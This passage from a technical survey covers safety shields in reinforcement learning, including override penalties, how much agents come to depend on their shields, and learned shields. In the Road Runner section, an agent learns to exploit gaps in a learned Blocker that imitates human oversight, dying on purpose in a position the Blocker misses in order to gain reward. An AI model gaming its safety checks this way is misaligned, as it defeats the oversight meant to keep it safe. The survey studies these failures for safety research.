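Results also depend on which safe action replaces an unsafe one. In the quadrotor task, random safe actions worked better than the backup controller's action for TD3, soft actor-critic and PPO with discrete actions, but not for PPO with continuous actions. Random replacements make the agent explore the whole range of safe actions, whereas a backup controller returns the same action every time. Krasowski and colleagues also describe work on energy systems by Ceusters and colleagues (2023) in which the backup controller did better.

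Penalising overrides helped more consistently. A constant penalty for each override gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides when averaged over the five algorithms, whether the shield replaced actions or projected them. For PPO with discrete actions and projection, the penalty reduced the share of steps with an override from 46% to 2% and raised the reward from −0.34 to −0.24.

The benchmark also suggests that the advice to learn from executed actions does not suit every algorithm. PPO with discrete actions and random replacement had a reward of −0.42 when it recorded the executed actions and −0.13 when it recorded its own proposals. The shield overrode 82% of its actions in the first case and 2% in the second. PPO is designed to learn from data produced by its current policy, and actions chosen by the shield don't come from that policy. TD3 can learn from data produced by other policies,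 and it did about equally well either way. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend recording executed actions only for algorithms that, like TD3, can learn from other policies' data.

Markgraf and colleagues studied projection in more detail on four tasks: the pendulum, a quadrotor, a robot that navigates around obstacles, and an energy system that balances indoor temperature against electricity costs. They used TD3 and A2C, another actor-critic algorithm, with seven training runs per setting. Their penalty grows with the size of the correction.

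The effect of the penalty depended on the task. For A2C, it raised the reward considerably on the pendulum and the quadrotor and slightly on the energy system, but lowered it slightly on the navigation task. In the pendulum and quadrotor tasks, the target state lies well inside the safe region, so an agent that avoids corrections also performs well. In the navigation task, the shortest path runs close to the obstacles, so the penalty can push the agent away from it.

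These results are for the best of four penalty strengths. On the pendulum, too strong a penalty could reduce the reward significantly, so designers would have to tune the penalty for each task.

### When shields speed up learning and when they slow it down

A shield speeds up learning most when unsafe actions would otherwise cut exploration short. Suppose a goal is 20 steps away and an exploring agent has a 10% chance of crashing at each step. Even if it always moves toward the goal, it gets there in only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its runs. If the goal is the only source of reward, the agent learns little from the other 88% except that crashing is bad. A shield that prevents the crashes lets the agent reach the goal in many more runs.

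The shield can also take over the hardest part of a task. In the first drone demonstration, most of the difficulty was avoiding the other drone. The shield handled that, so the agent only had to learn the way to the target. Even when a task has no single difficult part, a shield leaves the agent fewer actions to try. Krasowski and colleagues found that their shielded agents converged about as fast as unshielded ones or faster, and earned more reward at the start of training.

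A shield can also replace some data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that learn only from a fixed dataset. With small datasets, the shielded methods earned more reward than the unshielded ones, both on average and in the worst 1% of cases. With enough data, both performed similarly. The worst-case advantage was greatest in Pac-Man, the largest of the four test environments.

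Shields slow learning when they hide useful information. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that visiting unsafe states can help an agent to generalise and understand its task. A shielded agent doesn't see what happens in those states, and learns at most that some of the actions it proposes have no effect of their own.

Projection can also stall training, because it turns many unsafe actions into the same safe one. In an illustration by Markgraf and colleagues, a policy stalled this way and never reached the best safe action. An inaccurate critic can help, since its errors may give the agent a direction to improve in.

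Recording the wrong action after an override can also impair an agent's learning, as the PPO results above show. A pre-shield avoids this problem for discrete actions because the system always executes the action the agent chooses.

Finally, the shield may block the agent from reaching the reward, as the strict shield of Yang and Yoshida did. This can look like slow learning, but a slow agent will keep improving with more training, while a blocked agent levels off at the best policy its shield allows.

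### Computing cost

Some shields do nearly all their computation before training. TempestPy, the shielding software that accompanies MiniGridSafe, computes the risk of every action in every state once and stores the results, so the shield only looks them up during training. The current software lists every state individually, which limits it to small environments. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

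Continuous systems have too many states to list, so their shields have to calculate at every step. The amount of computation depends on how the shield intervenes. As Krasowski and colleagues explain, replacing an unsafe action with a backup command requires only one safe action, however many actions the agent has. Masking discrete actions requires checking each one. Projection requires solving an optimisation problem, which is fast only if the problem has a convenient form.

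Looking several steps ahead can take much more computation. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and colleagues (2021) wrote more than 40 safety properties for about 30 Atari games and found that the best available agents reliably satisfied only a few of them. They then added a shield that searches up to five steps ahead in the game emulator. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 18 possible joystick inputs, there are about 1.9 million sequences of five inputs. The rollout filter of Oh and colleagues can look 100 steps ahead because it follows only the one sequence that its backup controller produces.

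Another way to save time is to run the shield only where it might be needed. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) use verification tools to find the situations in which a trained network might act unsafely, and turn the shield on only in those situations. This significantly reduces the computing overhead of checking every decision, though the saving depends on how often the agent enters such situations. The analysis applies only to the network examined, so the designers have to repeat it if the agent keeps learning.

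Training can also become slower. Markgraf and colleagues found that computing gradients through the filter took 3 to 12 times as long as treating the filter as part of the environment. The difference was smallest in the navigation task, where the filter only checks whether a single point lies inside a set. In the other tasks, it must check that a whole set of possible next states is safe. The slowdown is not always large, however. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), which shields options, or courses of action that last several steps, reports similar training times for all the methods it compares.

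### Limits of the comparisons

Most of these tasks are small. Yang and Yoshida's grids have at most 25 cells, and the two systems in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark have two and six state variables. Oh and colleagues' car is more complex, with 40 or 72 sensor readings, but its surroundings hardly change. Some newer work tests a wider range of tasks. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, uses six environments with several agents, including a robot warehouse and a platoon of cars.

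In nearly all these experiments, the shield's model was also correct by construction. MiniGridSafe generates the model from the definition of the environment. The rollout filter looks ahead in the same simulator the car drives in. Krasowski and colleagues drew their random disturbances from the range the shield allows for. Zero violations under these conditions confirm that the software works as the proofs predict, but they do not show how often a shield would fail if its model were wrong.

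The rewards are also higher than they would be in practice, because designers who have to estimate the model need a more cautious shield. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found that agents earned less reward under their robust shields when the shields were built from few samples. Brorholt and colleagues include a benchmark agent whose shield uses the true model, so they can measure how much an imperfect model worsens the results.

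The baselines may be too weak. The drone demonstrations used default settings for all agents. Oh and colleagues ran CPO as its developers released it, with 64 neurons per layer where the other agents had 256. They chose the threshold of their own value filter after comparing results for several candidates. Both choices favour the filtered agents. Markgraf and colleagues tuned the learning settings for unshielded agents and then used the same settings with the filter, which favours the unshielded agents.

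Higher reward is also hard to interpret when violations reduce it. In the grid worlds, a violation carries a penalty, and in Safety Gymnasium, a violation ended the unfiltered baseline's run. A shield can therefore raise the reported reward by preventing violations, even if the agent is no better at the task. Reporting task success and violations separately, as Yang and Yoshida do, avoids this problem.

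The scores usually measure the agent and its shield together, because the shield stays active in the final test. An agent may score well because it has learned to act safely or because the shield keeps correcting it. Hamilton and colleagues tried to separate these two effects by also testing trained agents without the shield.

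## Experiments that add or remove the shield after training

To find out whether an agent relies on its shield, researchers train the agent with the shield, then test the trained policy with and without it. If success or reward falls sharply without the shield, the agent relies on it.

A shield improves the results of many careless agents, including some that never trained with one. So if an agent performs worse when researchers remove its shield, that doesn't prove that training with the shield did harm. Researchers also need a comparison group that trained without the shield, and they need to test it both with and without the shield.

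### Docking a spacecraft

Hamilton and colleagues ran both tests on 880 agents. Each agent learned one of three tasks with PPO or soft actor-critic (SAC). The simplest task was to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. In the other two, one in two dimensions and one in three, a spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another and has to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The shield enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches, from about 0.5 metres per second at 150 metres. Breaking this limit doesn't end the run, but arriving too fast counts as a crash.

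The docking tasks used four kinds of run time assurance: filters that switch to a backup controller and filters that make the smallest correction, each in an explicit and an implicit version. Hamilton and colleagues compared five ways of training, with ten random seeds for each combination:

- no shield;
- no shield, with a penalty for each violation;
- a shield, with no penalty;
- a shield, with a penalty for each override;
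- a shield, with the agent recording the executed action instead of its own proposal.

On the pendulum, agents showed almost no dependence on the shield. By the end of training, most PPO agents no longer triggered overrides, so removing the shield had no effect on them. The exceptions were the agents that recorded executed actions.

Docking was harder. The table shows the success rates of PPO agents in the two-dimensional task with the shield on and then off.

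| Filter | Trained without shield | Without shield, violations penalised | With shield | With shield, overrides penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, explicit | 0.60 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.68 | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.88 → 0.89 |
| Switching, implicit | 0.73 → 0.27 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.92 → 0.34 | 0.73 → 0.46 |
| Smallest correction, explicit | 0.61 → 0.37 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.96 → 0.23 | 0.93 → 0.80 |
| Smallest correction, implicit | 0.49 → 0.20 | 0.78 → 0.76 | 0.96 → 0.19 | 0.95 → 0.77 |

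Hamilton and colleagues use the implicit switching filter as their main example of dependence. Removing it after training cut success from 0.92 to 0.34, or from 0.73 to 0.46 for agents that had been penalized for overrides. But agents that had never trained with this filter also did much worse without it, falling from 0.73 to 0.27. With the filter off, agents trained with it did slightly better than those trained without it, so the filter did not make them worse at docking on their own. Neither group had learned to respect the speed limit, because their reward did not include it. Agents penalized for violations did learn it, and they performed about equally well with and without the filter.

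In three dimensions, with the same kind of filter, agents penalized for overrides did no worse when the shield was removed. They succeeded in 89% of runs with it and 92% without it.

Success rates can also hide an agent's dependence on its shield. Hamilton and colleagues recommend the explicit switching filter because agents trained with it kept succeeding without it. In the two-dimensional docking task, turning the filter off lowered the unpenalised agents' success rate only from 0.85 to 0.83, but they then broke the speed limit in about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. The agents that had been penalised for overrides broke it about once in 703 steps without the filter.

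Whether an agent became dependent also varied with the random seed, so Hamilton and colleagues describe it as a matter of chance. As a control, they repeated the training without a shield for each of the four filters. The training set-up was the same each time, but the success rate with the shield off still ranged from 0.20 to 0.47, so small differences elsewhere in the table may mean little.

Hamilton and colleagues also concluded that dependence is less common with SAC than with PPO. The docking tasks are weak evidence for this because the SAC agents hardly ever docked, so their success rate could hardly fall. Their reward did fall. In the two-dimensional task with the explicit smallest-correction filter, agents penalized for overrides during training scored about 0 with the filter and −42 without it. The reward function was designed with PPO in mind, which may be why SAC did so badly.

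### Unfair comparisons

Hamilton and colleagues ran such a large study partly because they distrusted earlier results. They had tried to reproduce published comparisons using the original code, and found that some gave only the safe agents easier starting states. Others made the unshielded agents learn to recover from states that no real system could recover from, such as a crash, or tuned the learning settings only for the new method. When Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared. They don't name the papers, so readers can't tell which results are affected.

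Hamilton and colleagues' comparison is also somewhat uneven. In the docking tasks, the penalty was 0.001 for each step with an override but at least 0.1 for each step above the speed limit. This difference may help explain why penalising violations often worked better than penalising overrides. They left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

### How large the penalty has to be

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) varied the size of the penalty for the filter's corrections. It used PPO to train a simulated drone to fly a figure-eight in five seconds, with a maximum score of 250. The permitted space is 5% smaller than the figure, so the drone has to cut the ends short. The filter plans 20 steps ahead and makes the smallest correction that keeps the drone safe. The penalty is the squared size of the correction multiplied by a fixed weight.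 The scores below leave out all penalties.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

The average loss of performance disappeared between weights of 1 and 10. A designer who tested only with the filter on would see scores of 214 and 211 and could not tell that one group of agents could barely fly without it. With the filter on, the highest weight scored about 12 points below the best setting.

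Without the filter, even the agents that kept their scores left the permitted space, though less often as the weight increased. As in the docking task, an agent can perform as well without the shield and still need it for safety.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) provide clearer evidence that training behind a shield can leave an agent worse off. Their agent must cross a flat area to a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, and they tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts. Agents trained with a filter but no override penalty reached the goal in 98.8% of layouts when tested with the filter and 38.7% without it. Agents that had never had a filter reached it in 51.4%. Agents trained with both a filter and a penalty reached it in 99.0% with the filter and 92.7% without it.

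The penalty accounted for most of this improvement. Agents that trained with the penalty alone, and never had a filter, reached the goal in 91.9% of layouts. The filter mainly made training safer. It also helped somewhat when the researchers added random disturbances during training. In that case, agents trained with both the penalty and the filter succeeded in 91.7% of layouts after the filter was removed, compared with 87.6% for agents trained with the penalty alone.

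This penalty grows with the distance between the proposed action and a safe one, so it gives the agent information it would lack with a filter alone, which replaces many different unsafe proposals with the same action.

Yang, Werner and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot in simulation with the filter and the penalty. They ran the real robot without a filter because it has limited computing power and noisy sensor readings. The robot avoided obstacles even when its operator's commands would have led to a collision. It also climbed stairs with steps 0.3 metres high, which a policy without the safety training could not do. The demonstration shows that a robot can keep safe behaviour it learned with a shield after the shield is removed, but the shield's guarantee no longer applies.

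Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, trained a simulated running robot with interventions and varied the penalty for them. Larger penalties made the final policy safer but lowered its reward. The penalty needed for safety depended on the rule for intervening, and with one rule any penalty above zero was enough.

### Recording the executed action

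Recording the executed action did not make PPO agents less dependent on the shield, even though it let them learn from safe examples. In Hamilton and colleagues' docking tasks, these agents succeeded in at most 3% of runs, with or without the shield. On the pendulum, they still triggered about 28 overrides in 200 steps after training, and without the shield the pendulum left the safe range after about 65 steps on average.

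SAC agents that recorded executed actions balanced the pendulum equally well with and without the shield, but so did nearly all SAC agents that recorded their own proposals. Recording executed actions therefore had no clear benefit there either. This is consistent with the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, in which recording executed actions suited only algorithms that can learn from another policy's data.

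### Switching the shield off gradually

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tried to wean agents off the shield during training. The agents move through six small grid worlds whose full state they can't observe. In one, the agent has to reach an exit before a faster robot catches it, but sees only nearby cells. The shield keeps track of every state the agent might be in and allows only actions that are safe in all of them.

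Carr and colleagues trained the agents with the shield for 1,000 episodes, then removed it, either at once or gradually, and continued training. In the gradual version, the shield acts at each step with a probability that falls from 1 to 0. The agent therefore starts to experience the consequences of unsafe actions while the shield still blocks most of them.

With the policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE, agents without a shield violated the specification in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, and 1,023 times after training. Removing the shield suddenly reduced these numbers to 1,867 and 502, and removing it gradually reduced them to 27 and 5. With gradual removal, the count during training was low partly because the shield was still active some of the time, so the count after training is better evidence that the agents had learned to avoid danger themselves. These agents' rewards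 also stayed close to those of agents that kept the shield.

Even when the shield was removed suddenly, the agents were safer than if they had never had one. Rewards in these grid worlds are rare, and the shielded agents had already found some before losing the shield. They also had thousands of episodes to adapt afterwards, unlike the agents in the on/off tests, whose policies were fixed.

When a shield is removed gradually, the agent learns from violations, so this method is unsuitable where a single violation would be unacceptable, unless training takes place in a simulator. Carr and colleagues recommend gradual removal for shields that are too cautious, where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not dangerous. Removing the shield can also make the finished agent easier to verify, because the analysis no longer has to include the shield.

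### Adding a shield to an agent that trained without one

The reverse case is common because designers can add a post-shield to almost any finished agent. The agent then proposes actions as if the shield did not exist. At the edge of the safe region, it may repeatedly push outwards and get pushed back, which Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues call chattering.

In their simulations, the drone trained without a filter or a penalty dropped from 222 points to 200 when they added the filter. Its motor commands also changed much more abruptly. On their measure of how fast the commands vary, it scored 16.4, compared with 7.5 for agents trained with the filter and a penalty weight of 1, and 3.8 for those with a weight of 10.

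They then flew a real drone with the filter on, five times for each policy. Out of a maximum score of 375, the policy trained with neither a filter nor a penalty scored 264, and the best policy trained with the filter scored 316. A policy trained without the filter but with a penalty for violations scored 312, and its commands were smoother than those of the other two. An agent can therefore work well with a shield it didn't train with if it has already learned where the limits are.

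Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Turning Safety into Competence* that safety doesn't guarantee good performance in a contest. They simulated matches between two four-legged robots on a field of about 5 by 3 metres, where each robot tries to reach the opponent's end first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Wu and colleagues trained agents without a filter, using four standard methods that discourage violations, and then added a filter for the matches.

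The filter raised the share of games without a violation by up to 22 percentage points, but win rates changed by at most 7 points in either direction. In a second version, with one attacker and one defender, the win rate of the strongest of the four methods fell from 68% to 46%, and its violations did not decrease. Agents that had trained with the filter won about 77% of games in both versions. According to Wu and colleagues, agents trained without it kept proposing unsafe actions, and the frequent overrides disrupted their play.

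Training with the filter can't help if the filter blocks the task. In Hamilton and colleagues' three-dimensional docking task, agents that had learned without a shield, but with a penalty for violations, succeeded in 80% of runs when tested without one. When tested with the implicit smallest-correction filter, which intervened at every step, they succeeded in 3%. Agents that had trained with that filter did no better.

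### Learning when to act

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that choose both an action and how long to hold it. Holding an action longer saves communication and computing but leaves less time to correct mistakes. The shield predicts the state at the end of the chosen interval. If that state is unsafe, a backup controller takes over and the next decision comes after the shortest possible interval. The agent receives a large penalty for each override.

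They trained agents with and without this system. On a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole and a drone that moves in a vertical plane, the shielded agents held their actions 1.27 to 1.84 times as long as the unshielded ones. The unshielded drone also strayed about three times as far from its target position. The unshielded agents had no override penalty either, so the comparison does not show whether the shield or the penalty caused the improvement.

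Haroon and colleagues did not remove the shield from a trained agent. Their trained agent for a drone moving in three dimensions triggered no overrides in any of the reported tests, so it would have behaved the same in them without the shield. An agent may need the shield more when conditions change. In the cart-pole task, the shield intervened in 0.04% of steps under normal conditions, but in about 14% when the system was 30% lighter than in training.

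The choice of algorithm mattered here too, but in the opposite direction from the docking experiments. PPO either chose the shortest intervals or kept triggering the shield, while SAC and deep Q-learning learned to use long intervals.

### When dependence matters

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that an agent's dependence on the filter is not a problem if the filter stays on after training. This is correct as long as the shield's assumptions hold, because the safety proof covers the agent and the shield together. For this reason, Wu and colleagues use the same filter during training and deployment. In such a system, the more likely mistake is to add a shield the agent has never trained with.

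An agent's dependence on its shield is a problem if the shield may be absent. A car's shield might be active only on public roads, a robot might lack the computing power to run one, or the computer running the shield might fail.

An agent's reliance on its shield also matters when the shield is present but imperfect. Suppose a shield misses one unsafe proposal in 10,000, each independently. With the explicit switching filter in the two-dimensional docking task, the unpenalised PPO agents triggered about 242 overrides per run, so such a shield would miss at least one of their unsafe proposals in about 2.4% of runs. The agents penalised for overrides triggered about one per run, which would reduce the figure to about 0.01%. An agent that avoids danger by itself therefore adds a second layer of protection, because it relies on the shield less often.

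This protection can come with little loss of performance while the filter is on. In the drone simulations, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 removed the average performance loss without the filter. With the filter, it lowered performance by about 3 points out of 214, which is well within the random variation between runs.

Testing whether an agent depends on its shield is risky on a real vehicle, because half of the test runs without the shield. Designers can count overrides instead, but the count also depends on how cautious the filter is. Hamilton and colleagues added filters to agents that had learned to avoid violations without a shield. In the two-dimensional docking task, these agents broke the speed limit about once per run on their own. The explicit switching filter also intervened about once per run, but the explicit smallest-correction filter intervened about 135 times.

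## Experiments with shields that are themselves learned

The estimate at the end of the previous section treated the shield's misses as independent, with a probability of one in 10,000. That may be reasonable for a random sensor fault, but not for a shield that is itself a trained network, because the network makes the same mistake whenever it gets the same input. An agent that comes across a mistake can return to it, and will learn to if doing so earns reward.

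### Why train a shield

Most of the shields described so far need a model of the environment, which can be hard to write. An Atari game, for example, is displayed as images of 210 × 160 pixels, and nobody has a compact list of the images from which losing a life is unavoidable. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) adds that hand-written models of complex environments tend to contain inaccuracies and human biases.

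Labels are often easier to get. A person may recognise a dangerous move on sight, or an automatic check may detect a violation just after it occurs. Researchers can train a network on these labels and use it as the shield. The network may be a classifier that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, or a critic that estimates the probability of a later violation.

The safety proof no longer applies, because it requires every action the shield allows to be safe. Designers can measure the network's error rate on test data, but that rate does not limit how often the agent will get an unsafe action through. Suppose a game has 10,000 distinct ways to lose a life and the shield recognises 9,990 of them. An agent that tries them all equally often gets through in 0.1% of its attempts. If one of the ten that the shield misses earns more reward than playing properly, training makes the agent repeat it,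 and the share of its fatal moves that get through approaches 100%, while the network's error rate on the original test data stays the same.

### Learning to block from a human

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested a learned shield in *Trial without Error*. Their method, human-intervention reinforcement learning, starts with a person watching the agent play a slowed-down game. The person replaces each catastrophic action with a safe one before it takes effect, and the agent receives a penalty for the attempt. After about 4.5 hours, a neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then replaces the person and screens the agent's actions at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours of training.

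The researchers set the Blocker's threshold to make missed catastrophic actions less likely, at the expense of blocking more safe ones. They also chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the person needed no skill at the game. A formal shield has a harder task because it sometimes has to act many steps ahead.

The experiments used three Atari games. In Pong, the agent must keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, a rule invented for the experiment. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well.

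### A rewarding way to die

In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by letting the bird die at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level instead of playing the second, which takes a long time to master. Researchers already knew that agents learn to do this, and the Blocker was supposed to prevent it.

At first, deaths were rare apart from a few brief spikes. After about 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Videos showed that the Blocker still stopped the usual trick, but the agent had found another version, in which it ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues presume that the network failed because this position looks different from the others. In preliminary runs, agents had found other gaps in an even earlier Blocker.

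Such a gap was especially harmful because the Blocker both stopped fatal moves and triggered the penalty for them, so a fatal move it failed to recognise was neither blocked nor penalised. The Blocker also could not learn from the deaths it missed, because its training had ended when the person left.

Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the network. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for agents with no oversight. Human labelling errors had therefore probably caused much of the problem. But the new rate still amounts to 100 deaths per million frames, and an agent might find another exploit even with the labels corrected.

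### Why the method held in Pong

The Pong Blocker learned from one agent's games, then stopped every forbidden move by the other agents the researchers tried. These included agents with different networks and settings, one with a different learning algorithm, and one that had trained on a version of Pong that rewarded it for entering the forbidden zone.

One reason is that the rule in Pong depends only on the paddle's visible height. About 120 examples of forbidden moves were enough to teach it. Deaths in Road Runner are more varied, so a training set of similar size is more likely to leave some out. The other reason is that entering the zone earns nothing in ordinary Pong, so an agent that got past the Blocker would have gained nothing by doing it again.

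The agent that sought the zone only partly helps to separate these explanations. Its earlier training gave it a habit of heading for the zone, and the Blocker still kept it out, which suggests that the Blocker had few errors to find. However, the agent later mastered Pong, so it was presumably playing for the ordinary reward by then. A harder test would keep rewarding the agent for entering the zone while the Blocker was active.

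Covering a more varied set of catastrophes takes far more human time, which Saunders and colleagues estimate as

time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong, this gives 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent has learned to avoid the zone, it attempts a forbidden move only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples from it would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where agents may need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges, a person would have to watch for at least a year.

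### Safety critics and recovery policies

Later methods replaced the human's judgement with predictions learned from recorded failures. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains a safety critic and restricts the agent to actions with a low estimated risk of failure. In simulated control tasks, its agents failed substantially less often during training than agents trained with earlier methods. The method guarantees safety under standard assumptions, but the paper leaves open how to handle inputs unlike the critic's training data, such as the one the Road Runner agent found.

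*Recovery RL* (2020) also learns the backup controller, a recovery policy that takes over when a violation seems likely. It first uses existing data to learn which situations are dangerous. Its ratio of task successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than that of earlier methods in six simulated domains, and 3 times higher on a physical robot that avoided obstacles using camera images. These results do not guarantee a limit on the number of violations.

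Learned critics are still common. The value filter of Oh and colleagues relies on one, and Wu and colleagues combine one with a learned backup policy in their robot contests. Wu and colleagues' filter adjusts an unsafe action in a fixed number of small steps, looking for the nearest action that the critic rates as safe, and uses the backup if it finds none. This search could end at an action that the critic wrongly rates as safe, even if the agent has not learned to exploit the critic.

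### Shields in a learned world model

He et al. instead let the agent learn the missing model, an approach they call latent shielding. Their agent, Dreamer, already trains a world model, which is a network that predicts future observations and rewards. It uses simulated runs from this model to improve its policy. They added a predictor of violations. Before each action, the shield simulates 10 or 20 short runs that begin with that action. If too many of them contain a predicted violation, the shield looks for another action, and if it finds no safe one, it picks one at random.

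This design addresses both weaknesses of the Road Runner Blocker. The world model keeps training on new data, including violations that the shield failed to prevent. The agent also receives a penalty for every violation, whether or not the shield predicted it. Both improvements depend on an automatic check that reports violations reliably.

This shield no longer has a formal guarantee, however, because it checks safety approximately, in the learned model, and only two to six steps ahead. The agent also has to visit unsafe states during training, because the network needs examples of them. An untrained shield might class every state as unsafe and prevent exploration, so He and colleagues leave it off at first.

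The experiments used two environments. In one, a grid world, the agent has to reach targets while avoiding forbidden cells. In the other, a car has to drive to the edge of a cliff without going over, and its controls sometimes stick. The table gives averages over five agents with no shield, with the learned shield, and with a shield like that of Giacobbe and colleagues, which looks ahead in the real simulator.

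| Environment | Total violations in training: none / learned / simulator | Violations per test episode: none / learned / simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed layout | 2,306 / 1,262 / 0 | 2.25 / 0.30 / 0 |
| Grid, varied layouts | 15,309 / 14,018 / 0 | 33.7 / 4.50 / 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 90 / 58 / 24 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 158 / 92 / 80 | 0.54 / 0.18 / 0.22 |

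After training, the learned shield reduced violations by a factor of about seven in both grids, but during training it reduced them by only 8% in the varied grid. A learned shield is therefore least useful early in training, when an agent is most likely to do something dangerous and a formal shield already gives its full protection.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, extended the method to Atari games. They added safety critics that estimate what happens after each imagined run ends, so the shield can account for 30 steps using imagined runs of 15. A separate backup policy, trained only to avoid violations, takes over when the risk is too high.

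They also prove a limited guarantee. To estimate the probability of a violation to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, the shield needs

*m* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

imagined runs. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, 738 runs are enough. But the proof assumes that the runs follow the true dynamics of the game. If the world model is wrong, more runs only give a more precise estimate of the wrong probability.

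In the game Assault, the shield reduced violations during training from 11,726 to 8,579, and the agent's best score rose from 34,753 to 57,504. In Seaquest, violations fell from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score also fell, from 11,400 to 7,040. Each result comes from a single training run, so part of the differences may be due to chance.

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later combined the method with DreamerV3, a newer version of the agent. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) extended the probabilistic guarantees to continuous states and actions.

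### Recovery-based shielding

The 2023 Atari shield predicts what will happen if the agent continues with its own policy. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, October 2026) instead estimates whether a backup policy could still keep the system safe after the proposed action, and allows the action if so. This test is closer to the definition of the safe region.

The method covers regular safety properties, which are rules whose violations a finite-state machine can detect from the history of the run. One such rule is that the submarine in Seaquest must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. As with other deadlines, the step count becomes part of the state.

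To limit the risk of a whole run to ε, the designers give each step *t* its own limit εₜ, and these limits add up to at most ε. The shield allows an action only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below εₜ. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the total risk then stays within ε whatever the agent proposes, if the backup policy is safe enough at the start and the shield calculates each risk correctly.

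How well the shield can calculate the risk depends on what it knows. The table shows results for a small version of Pac-Man in which at least 99% of runs should be safe.

| Source of the risk estimate | Guarantee | Safe runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | from the first step | 99.7% | 0.995 |
| Probabilities estimated from counts | with high probability, after enough data | 98.4% | 0.063 |
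| Learned critic | in the limit of training | 89.4% | 0.912 |
| No shield | none | 39.6% | 0.989 |

In Pac-Man, the hardest case, the shield with estimated probabilities came close to the target, but its agent earned almost no reward. The shield with a learned critic preserved most of the reward but allowed violations in about one run in ten. In eight other small tests, both shields met their target or missed it by less than 2.5 percentage points.

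Like the robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the shield with estimated probabilities needs data. Its guarantee holds only after the agent has tried every action in every state many times, including the dangerous ones. Without earlier data, the agent therefore has to take dangerous actions before the guarantee holds.

For larger environments, Goodall and Belardinelli combine the method with DreamerV3. The guarantee then holds only if the learned world model is accurate enough. Under the 30-step rule in Seaquest, violations fell from 17.9 to 2.5 per 10,000 steps, and the average score rose from 2,440 to 2,700. In a driving task, the violation rate fell from 8.4% to 0.4%, but the reward fell from 17.4 to 7.6. The older approximate shielding produced similarly few violations in both tasks.

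Goodall and Belardinelli also note that if an inaccurate shield lets through a dangerous action that earns a high reward, the agent may keep proposing that action after the shield has learned to block it. They prevent this by giving every blocked proposal a value of zero in the agent's estimates. Rewards in their setting are never negative, so a blocked action never looks better than an allowed one. This corrects the agent's estimate once the shield has improved, but it has no effect on errors the shield still makes.

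### A learned filter for a walking robot

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, October 2026) applies a safety critic to a simulated four-legged robot. A small stumble can make a fall unavoidable several steps later, so the critic predicts whether the robot will stay up over a short period. Half a second worked best. The critic combines predictions from five networks, giving more weight to the pessimistic predictions.

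If an action would lower the predicted safety too much, the filter changes it in the direction that raises the prediction fastest. The correction has a simple formula that gradients can pass through during training. An extra training term pulls the agent's proposals towards the corrected actions.

As the robot gets better at walking, it falls less often, so the critic has fewer falls to learn from and may forget what leads to them. Ju and colleagues therefore store unsafe examples separately and draw 80% of each training batch from them.

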